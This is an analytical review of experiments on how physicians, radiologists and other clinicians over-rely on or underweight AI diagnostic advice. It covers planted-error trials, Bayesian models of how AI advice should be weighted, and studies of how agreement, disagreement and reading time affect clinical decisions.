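In the Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 AI-trained physicians averaged 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice. Graders scored the final diagnosis, the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The model's altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram, a test of electrical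 activity in the muscles, that was not in the case the physicians received.

The flawed advice also made physicians' first-choice diagnoses less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

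Most of these physicians probably resisted most of the errors. Only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained an error. If physicians in that group got 90.5% of the three sound cases right, they must have got about 62% of the other three right to average 76.1%. Some of them had not consulted the model, so the 62% figure doesn't show how many read the wrong diagnosis and rejected it.

The physicians' training had covered how to evaluate a model's output. The trial shows that such a course does not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but as Bihorac points out, it can't show how much the course helped, because nobody went without it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

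### Would the same error from a colleague do as much harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the Pakistani trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source rather than automation bias. Physicians might have done equally badly if the same errors had come from a consultant's note or a textbook. The trial had no group that received the errors from a human source, so its results can't rule this out.

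The myasthenia case gives the objection some support. The altered advice offered an opinion, but it also reported an electromyogram result that did not exist. Physicians routinely accept test results they have not seen, so one who believed the report would have been reasoning from false information, which is different from trusting a computer's judgement over her own. But the case description included antibodies and drooping eyelids, which pointed clearly to myasthenia gravis. A physician who set these aside in favour of the model's diagnosis of ALS showed automation bias as it is usually defined, whether or not a colleague could have misled her in the same way.

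The disagreement is partly about what the term should mean. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, describes automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions". Researchers can show that physicians over-rely on these suggestions without running a comparison, but they need to compare them with non-technological suggestions to show that physicians over-rely on them because they are technological.

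The same objection applies to the experiments on mammograms and respiratory failure. Dratsch and colleagues attributed every suggestion to AI. Jabbour and colleagues included a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, but only for one case, which always came last, so it can't be compared directly with the AI's scores.

#### The same advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested how wrong advice affects physicians' decisions. They recruited 265 physicians in the US and Canada: 138 radiologists and 127 who worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history, a set of findings and a suggested diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two randomly chosen ones.

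Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both sources as performing on par with experts. The label could therefore affect the physicians' decisions only through their beliefs about computers and colleagues.

Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it appeared to come from AI or from Dr. Johnson. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. The apparent source of the advice made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group.

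Although the losses were similar, at 40 and 38 points, the other physicians, who had less training, were worse than the radiologists at telling good advice from bad. The team reported how many physicians rejected both, one or neither of their two pieces of wrong advice. By calculation from those shares, radiologists accepted about 50% of wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. Radiologists accepted about 90% of right diagnoses and the other physicians about 75%.

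Gaube and colleagues called physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong diagnoses, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of other physicians met this definition. But two cases are too few to show that a physician is generally susceptible. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to the actual 28% and 28%. Radiologists may differ a good deal in how readily they defer, but these figures are weak evidence that they do.

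The harm from wrong advice varied by case. The gap was large for two X-rays with abnormalities in places readers are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Physicians seem to have accepted an error most readily where they would have struggled to find the right answer themselves, which fits the objection that the trials measure the effect of wrong information.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they were not significantly less likely to follow it. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. They were most accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI and came with marks on the X-ray. All of the advice was correct, however, so the experiment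 does not directly show how clinicians respond to AI errors.

#### How much the label experiment can settle

Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human, but their data don't rule out a moderate one. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, both under the same label. For radiologists, the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval in which the odds of a correct diagnosis under one label range from 14% lower to 2.2 times as high as under the other. At the upper end, a radiologist with a 50% chance of a correct diagnosis under one label would have about a 69% chance under the other. The experiment gives good evidence that human advice can also mislead physicians badly, but weaker evidence that it misleads them as much as AI advice does.

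The scoring was also generous, because physicians who disagreed with a wrong suggested diagnosis got credit even if the alternative they proposed was wrong too. The experiment had no group without advice, so some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment outside medicine that did include such a group. Students judging résumés scored 68% without advice and 58% with wrong advice.

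The comparison is also limited because the two sources of advice differed only in their labels. Dr. Johnson's opinion appeared on the screen with the X-ray, before the physician had formed a view. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and then discuss it. An AI tool can give its advice at the start of every case and typically offers no discussion. If early advice and the lack of discussion increase deference, AI could mislead clinicians more than colleagues do in practice, even though changing the label on identical advice makes no difference.

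### Which results concern machines in particular?

None of the three main planted-error experiments shows that clinicians defer more to machines than to people. Only one result covered so far points in that direction. In Bruun and colleagues' experiment, palliative care professionals gave survival estimates more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced them. But only the algorithm came with an assurance of its accuracy, and Gaube and colleagues found no clear difference when they gave the human and AI sources the same credentials. The extra weight may therefore have been a response to the stated accuracy.

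The experiments found evidence of automation bias. Deferring to a machine against other available evidence is automation bias even if a human advisor would have had just as much influence. By this definition, the respiratory failure experiment provides the strongest evidence of the three. Its clinicians were right 73% of the time with the patient's history, test results and X-ray alone, and 62% of the time with the same kinds of information plus a biased prediction. The prediction must have led some of them away from conclusions that the evidence supported.

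The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial provide weaker evidence because neither measured unaided accuracy. Still, the wrong suggestions probably made the inexperienced radiologists less accurate. They chose the correct category only 20% of the time, and only extremely poor readers would do that badly on their own.

The right remedy depends on whether a colleague's mistake would mislead clinicians just as badly as an AI's, although this makes no difference to the patient. Warnings that AI can be wrong might be enough if clinicians trust advice too much because it comes from a computer, but they would leave much of the problem in place if clinicians tend to accept any plausible advice that they can't easily check.

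## When do clinicians give AI too little weight?

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by disregarding correct AI advice. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice tend to obscure this loss, because many of them make the AI wrong far more often than a usable product would be. In experiments with more accurate AI, clinicians often adjusted their judgments toward its advice less than its accuracy warranted.

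### An AI that outperformed most radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the image, so a radiologist with the history had information that the AI lacked.

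For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present, then recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The AI also gave its predictions as probabilities. The main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something such as fluid or pus clouds part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

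Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case and counted a finding as present if their probability estimates averaged more than 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists. Several other ways of setting the standard gave similar results.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of diseased from healthy cases. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the score to 0.88. Yet the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve significantly when they saw the AI's predictions, although it rose by 4% when they saw the clinical history.

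The radiologists gave the AI some weight, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's narrowed by 18% when they could see its predictions. In a survey at the end, only 16% rated the AI inaccurate.

### How an ideal reader would use the AI's score

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader. This hypothetical reader follows the rules of probability exactly and knows how often disease is present for each combination of human opinion and AI score. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% equals odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

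Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain finding, which is odds of 0.25. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, or odds of 0.67. The AI gives 60%, or odds of 1.5. The AI's score on its own therefore multiplies the initial odds by 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, means that such a score is six times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it.

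If the AI's evidence were entirely separate from the radiologist's, the ideal reader would multiply the two:

0.67 × 6 = 4, which is a probability of 80%

The answer is higher than either opinion because both are well above the 20% starting point, and separate grounds for suspicion add up.

But the radiologist's and the AI's estimates come from the same X-ray. If the same shadow raised both, the radiologist has already counted much of the AI's evidence. The likelihood ratio should therefore be calculated among patients whose X-rays look equally suspicious to the radiologist. If an AI score of 60% is only 1.5 times as common in those patients who have the finding as in those who don't, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1, and the radiologist's estimate should rise from 40% to 50%. If the AI merely duplicated the radiologist's reading, the estimate should stay at 40%.

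The researchers described actual radiologists with a formula that allows for imperfect weighting. They wrote it in logarithms, but it is equivalent to this:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's score)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for the overlap. "Automation neglect" means that b is smaller than d, so the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to her own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call the reverse "automation bias." They use the term to describe how a reader weighs evidence in general, not whether she should have made a different decision in a particular case.

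The best-fitting version of the formula gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own opinion a weight of 0.88. In the example, 6 to the power of 0.26 is about 1.6, and 0.67 to the power of 0.88 is about 0.70. Multiplying these gives final odds of about 1.1, or a probability of 53%. If the AI and the radiologist had provided separate evidence, their combined evidence would have justified a probability of 80%.

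### Why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse

Automation neglect can't fully explain the results. A radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, just not far enough, so the AI should never make her decisions worse on average. But the radiologists became less accurate when the AI's predicted probability of a finding was in the middle range, and more accurate when it was very low. The AI also improved their accuracy when they had been unsure and reduced it when they had been confident that a finding was absent. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

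Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to a further error, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's score as if it were separate from the evidence they had already seen in the image. This can lead a radiologist to count the same finding twice, and can even shift her judgment in the wrong direction.

Suppose a radiologist sees a conspicuous shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of the finding at 60%, but the AI gives only 30%. If the AI normally gives a much higher score to X-rays with such a shadow, the low score is a reason for doubt, even though 30% is above the 20% starting point and would count in favour of the finding on its own. The ideal reader would therefore lower her estimate, but a radiologist with the fitted weights would raise hers slightly, to 62%.

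The experiment produced this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability was higher with AI than without it, whereas the ideal reader's would have been lower. In the cases where the researchers expected ignoring the overlap to push readers the wrong way, AI increased the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4.2 percentage points, but would have reduced the ideal reader's by 8.5 points.

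A radiologist who recognised the overlap would be right to discount the AI somewhat, so a low weight isn't necessarily a mistake. However, when the researchers adjusted the likelihood ratio for overlap in two versions of the formula, the AI's weight was still only 0.25 in one and 0.53 in the other, while the weight on the radiologists' own opinion was about 1 in both. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

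The ideal reader is a demanding standard because she knows exactly how the AI's scores relate to disease, whereas the radiologists had only a description of the AI's past performance and 50 example X-rays with its output. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken understanding of the AI. Results varied widely among the radiologists, and 48% improved with AI. Based on the group's overall behavior, the researchers calculated that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

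### Skin lesions, brain scans and second opinions

Dermatologists gave AI even less weight in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025). The 223 participants, who had an average of 15 years' experience, classified images of skin lesions and could revise their answers after seeing AI advice, some of which was deliberately wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

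The dermatologists kept most of their answers whether or not the AI was right, so the 86% doesn't show that they judged its advice well. They gave up 14% of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected 10% of their wrong answers after right advice. They finished with the right answer in 32% of these 1,953 disagreements, while following the AI every time would have given them the right answer in 71%. Küper controlled how often the AI was wrong, so this gap would be different with another tool.

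*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. The cases included knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy videos, and the simulated AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time, ranging from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee scans.

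In the pooled results, clinicians who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one kept their mistake more often than they corrected it. Those who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice were several times more likely to keep their answer than to give it up. Keeping one's own answer can be sensible, and in two of the six experiments the AI was less accurate than the average clinician.

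#### Bleeding on brain scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found, in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, that under-reliance on correct AI advice harmed diagnostic performance more than following wrong advice. The 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each reviewed every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. Under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty.

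*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with unaided reading. For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to 88%. These gains exclude the cases where the AI was wrong.

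The AI was right in 40 of 50 cases, so participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of the correct predictions and follows half of the wrong ones. She makes six mistakes by rejecting the AI and five by following it, so under-reliance does more total damage even though she is over three times as likely to make a mistake when the AI is wrong. The trial's main result concerns the total damage from each type of error, so wrong advice could still have strongly influenced participants.

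### How one clinician can make both errors

A clinician can give AI too little weight in general and still make a mistake by following it. Suppose the radiologist with weights of 0.26 and 0.88 recommends follow-up whenever her probability exceeds 50%.

On one X-ray, the finding is absent. A clinician puts its probability at 40% and the AI gives 90%, so she raises her estimate to 64% and recommends an unnecessary follow-up. On another X-ray, the finding is present. She puts its probability at 10% and the AI gives 90%, but she raises her estimate only to 27% and doesn't recommend follow-up. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, an ideal reader would have reached 80% and caught the finding.

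In a planted-error experiment, the unnecessary follow-up would count as a harmful effect of AI. But with separate evidence, the ideal reader would have made the same mistake more confidently, because her probability would have risen to 96%. So a commission error alone can't show that a clinician gives AI too much weight.

This doesn't excuse every error in the planted-error experiments. In the myasthenia case from the Pakistani trial, an ideal reader would have given the right diagnosis a very high probability based on the antibodies, and only exceptionally strong contrary evidence could have overturned it.

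### Why studies find different failures

The share of wrong advice in an experiment can determine whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice appears to be the bigger problem. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject 21 AI recommendations each, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to tools of different accuracy.

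| Share of recommendations that are correct | Mistakes per 100 cases from accepting wrong advice | Mistakes per 100 cases from rejecting correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the experiment) | 26.2 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 15.6 |

At these rates, rejecting correct advice would account for more errors than accepting incorrect advice once the tool is right more than about 75% of the time. But the rates would probably change with the tool's accuracy. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, so participants could learn that the AI was unreliable.

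The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of the 2021 experiment on AI and human advice, in which Gaube and colleagues gave each physician six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Physicians who weren't radiologists accepted most of the wrong diagnoses, but they still made more errors by rejecting correct advice (an average of 1.5 each) than by accepting wrong advice (1.2). Radiologists made more errors by accepting wrong advice (1.0) than by rejecting correct advice (0.6).

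The effect of AI advice also depends on how difficult the cases are. Correct advice can't improve a diagnosis that the clinician would have got right anyway, so in a set of easy cases the AI can do little except mislead. Clinicians have more to gain from correct advice on subtle cases, so rejecting it there does more harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI helped most when radiologists had been unsure.

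Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same response by comparing it with different benchmarks. In the first example, the radiologist moved from 40% to 53% after the AI gave 60%. Her weight of advice is about 0.6, which looks like strong deference. But if the AI's evidence was separate from hers, she should have gone to 80%, so she relied on it far too little. If their evidence overlapped so much that the right answer was 50%, she relied on it slightly too much.

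Simple agreement rates have the same limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in a working hospital agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings of pulmonary embolism. Without knowing which of those findings were correct, we can't tell whether 84% is too high or too low.

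## What happens when the AI confirms or contradicts a first impression?

A clinician who already has a view of a case can see whether the AI's output matches it, but not which of the two is right. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a stroke, there are four possible combinations, because the first impression can be right or wrong and the AI can agree or disagree with it.

The table uses the same hypothetical doctor, who is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the same tool, which is right in 90. Their mistakes are again assumed to be unrelated.

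| First impression | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 cases: both are right | 8 cases: she may give up a correct answer |
| Wrong | 2 cases: both make the same mistake | 18 cases: she may correct her mistake |

The doctor has a reason to look again in the 26 cases where she and the AI disagree, but not in the two where they make the same error. In those two, she reaches the same wrong diagnosis whether she follows the AI or ignores it, so a researcher who counts changed diagnoses will miss both cases.

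The AI's agreement is still a reason for some confidence. The doctor is right in 72 of the 74 cases where the AI agrees with her, or 97%, compared with 80% on her own. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, a study of endoscopists judging growths in the bowel, describes AI output as one more piece of information, like the opinion of a colleague with slightly different expertise.

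But a blurred scan or an unusual tumour may mislead both the doctor and the AI. Suppose seven of the AI's ten mistakes fall on cases that she also gets wrong. They then agree in 84 of 100 cases, and she is right in 77 of those, or 92%, which is barely better than the AI's 90% alone. Agreement feels the same to her as it would if their mistakes were independent, although shared errors are more than three times as common.

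When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images. The clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them. Clinicians adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%), and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, they were correct in only 33 of 104 cases. Küper's dermatologists were far more reluctant to give up a first answer, so how clinicians respond to contradiction evidently varies a good deal between tasks and tools.

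The clinicians in the ear study corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The AI had disagreed with the correct diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the AI had agreed with it and the clinician changed it anyway, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than deference.

### When both make the same mistake

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of errors shared by the expert and the AI in the tumour-cell experiment with 28 pathology experts. They call it "false confirmation" when a wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human judgement.

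The team looked at cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off. In 78 of them, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first one and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the AI's estimate was further away. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.60 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. The expert's own first estimate had a coefficient of 0.25 in the first group and 0.47 in the second. The experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first one, with an average rating of 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

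Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave wrong advice more weight when it matched their own error. Their evidence is fairly weak. When an expert's first estimate and the AI's are close together, it is hard to determine from a regression which one the final estimate followed. The team also counted a case as falsely confirmed only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, and did not apply this filter to the other group. An expert who ignored the AI and overestimated the same image twice could therefore count as falsely confirmed.

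We would expect this difference in confidence if agreement reassures people, but images that look straightforward could also produce both agreement and confidence. It would be better evidence if the same expert were more confident about the same image when the AI agreed than when reading it unaided.

The team had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, but found signs of the opposite. For each point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate stayed about 0.65 points from the AI's without a countdown and 0.56 points with one. A simpler explanation may be that the experts gave all advice more weight when they were hurried, whether or not it matched their first view. Always moving 35% of the way to the AI's estimate without a countdown, and 44% with one, would produce the same figures.

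Rosbach and colleagues summarise an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians revised it, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of all errors in the experiment. The AI did not necessarily cause those errors, because the physicians had made them before they saw its advice. But its confirmation could do harm if a reassured physician skips a test or a second opinion that would have exposed the mistake.

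Some clinicians describe agreement with the AI as reassuring. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians decided whether to give a patient fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) while looking at several kinds of AI information. One participant learned that most clinicians had made the same choice and said it "gives me a little reassurance". Participants often became more confident in a plan they already had. Less often, they had no plan and adopted the AI's. Many others agreed with the AI's information but denied that it had influenced them.

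### Two years with a stroke AI

The way clinicians treat an AI tool can change over months of use as it confirms or contradicts their first impressions. In autumn 2017, two researchers visited the radiology department of a German university hospital, where radiologists had used an AI for stroke for almost two years. The researchers spent two days watching the radiologists use it and conducted 14 interviews with chief, senior and assistant physicians.

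The AI scored the extent of brain damage on CT scans and coloured the regions it rated as damaged. Most radiologists decided whether a patient was having a stroke before looking at its output, because several found it too slow for that first decision. They mainly used it afterwards, for the detailed report, so its output usually confirmed or contradicted a view they already held.

The researchers sorted the radiologists into three patterns of use. In one, radiologists used the AI more and more. They welcomed its agreement as a second opinion, especially when tired. One assistant physician described being "wrung out at four in the morning" and having the system confirm the diagnosis. When the AI disagreed, these radiologists checked whether they or the AI had made a mistake. They had learned, for example, that it sometimes mistook an old stroke for a new one, and they could check this against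 the patient's history. The researchers judged these radiologists' confidence in their own diagnostic ability to be low to medium, based on interviews and a short questionnaire.

Other radiologists, whose confidence was medium to high, recommended the AI to less experienced colleagues but did not let it affect their own decisions. They took agreement with their own reading as evidence that the AI was working and disagreement as evidence that it had erred, often without looking more closely at the scan. A third group had largely stopped using it. These radiologists tended to be highly confident, saw no benefit when the AI agreed with them and were irritated when it disagreed. They remembered the AI's errors and dismissed measurements from their own department that showed it was quite accurate.

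Radiologists could respond to the same contradiction by looking for the error, quickly dismissing the AI's result, or taking the disagreement as another reason to abandon the tool. A radiologist who dismisses every contradiction can't make a negative switch, from a correct answer to a wrong one, but also loses the chance to correct a mistake.

The first group faced a different risk. One assistant physician said that when nothing on the scan looked critical and the AI's score agreed, a quick pass over the images was enough. In clinical studies, the AI's specificity had been 90 to 95%, but its sensitivity only around 50%. If those figures apply to detecting stroke, a negative result from the AI should lower the estimated chance of stroke only from 10% to about 6%, which is weak support for a shorter look at the images.

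The case study can't show which pattern produced the most accurate diagnoses, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. The study covers one hospital and one product, and its accounts of past decisions come from the radiologists themselves. When they described specific patients, they mostly recalled cases where the AI had been wrong. They may have been less likely to recall or mention cases where it had caught their own mistakes.

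### Do clinicians slow down when the AI disagrees?

An AI that contradicts a clinician's first impression might protect patients by making the clinician pause. Researchers can observe a pause when the clinician takes extra time, looks at the screen more often, goes back to the patient's data or calls a senior colleague. A clinician may do one of these without the others, for instance by staring at a surprising recommendation without checking it against the chart.

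Few studies have timed clinicians' decisions separately for agreement and disagreement with an AI tool. One exception is *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, in which participants decided on ten cases with a recommendation from a tool. In the first five cases, the median time was 48 seconds when participants agreed with the tool and 61 seconds when they did not. In the last five, the tool also explained its recommendation, and the gap widened, with medians of 38 seconds for agreement and 84 seconds for disagreement.

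The explanations seem to have made agreement quicker, which is a concern if they lead people to stop checking. However, the cases with explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the speed. Disagreement took longer with explanations (84 seconds, compared with 61 without), but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the *World of ScoreCraft* experiment, sleep technologists classified short segments of sleep recordings with AI recommendations. On conventional recordings, they took 0.3 seconds longer per segment when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. On recordings from equipment that patients had attached themselves, the difference was 0.1 seconds.

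Eye tracking shows a similar pattern. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists each judge 16 images of skin lesions with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The dermatologists made an average of 14.2 fixations (brief rests of the gaze on one spot) per image when their diagnosis agreed with the AI's and 19.6 when it did not. In a second phase, when the AI's diagnoses came with explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. A fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the dermatologists looked at an image for roughly two seconds longer when they disagreed with the AI.

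Dermatologists tracked with a webcam and those tracked with a more precise eye tracker both looked more when they disagreed. The cause is uncertain, because difficult lesions may lead to both longer looks and more disagreement. Chanda and colleagues did find more fixations on images that divided the dermatologists, but the correlation was only 0.14 in the phase without explanations and almost zero in the phase with them.

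They also defined disagreement by the final diagnosis. A dermatologist who was surprised by the AI's answer, looked again and then accepted it would count as agreeing. The comparison therefore can't separate dermatologists whose first impression matched the AI's answer from those who changed their minds after seeing it.

#### Reading time in ordinary practice

A computer mark also mildly contradicts a radiologist's impression that a mammogram is normal. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, studied whether such marks slow radiologists down in clinical work. From their own experience, they suspected that radiologists disregard the marks when there are many.

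One study used records of 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read with CAD software. It measured reading time as the interval between signing one report and the next. It included only weekend sessions, when interruptions are rarer, and excluded unusually long intervals. Its model adjusted for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's assessment.

Each additional CAD mark increased the typical reading time by 4.35% (95% confidence interval 2.80 to 5.92). If a mammogram without marks takes two minutes to read, one with a single mark would take about 5 seconds longer, and one with four marks about 22 seconds longer. An earlier analysis of the same data had found no link, because it tested each radiologist separately and so had little statistical power.

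The extra time is evidence that radiologists don't simply ignore the marks. It doesn't prove that they spent that time on the marks, since tissue that triggers many marks may be slower to read anyway. The radiologists didn't know at the time that anyone would study their speed, so the research can't have changed how they worked, as it might have in a laboratory.

Clinicians may also lack the time to stop and think. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, notes that time constraints can worsen when an AI's recommendation differs from clinical judgement. It also describes radiologists who were willing to spend extra time reconciling the AI's findings with their own knowledge.

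### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed several kinds of pause in one experiment, in which 38 intensive care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI, and a researcher played the bedside nurse.

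The physicians first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor for the next hour. They also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Then they saw the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This last question distinguished physicians who only disagreed with the advice from those who thought it was dangerous.

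The team wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI. Each physician saw six, two of which the team had made unsafe by setting the dose of one or both drugs far too high or too low. For example, one would have sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Doctors who tried out the scenarios beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper.

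#### What the physicians decided

The abstract of the main paper gives rejection rates of 92% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 29% includes only recommendations that physicians stopped. The 92% includes the 83% of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped, plus cases in which they didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion, which Festor and colleagues assume would most likely have led to its rejection.

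In a like-for-like comparison, the physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so they could tell safe from unsafe advice fairly well. They let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help. Some of the stopped safe recommendations may reflect under-reliance, but sepsis has no agreed correct dose, and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

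Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% before any AI advice to 57% after unsafe advice. After safe advice the rate was 36%, not significantly lower than the initial 40%. Unsafe advice that contradicted their first impression therefore prompted some physicians to seek help. But many already wanted help before the AI had recommended anything, so a request in a particular case may have had little to do with the AI. Junior physicians asked in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%.

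Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's doses. They changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour) than after safe advice (80). The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

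A physician can therefore refuse to let a machine give the AI's dose and still move her own dose toward it. Unsafe vasopressor doses were far from what most physicians would choose, so giving the advice even a little weight could noticeably change a physician's dose. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which would have given a colleague a chance to intervene.

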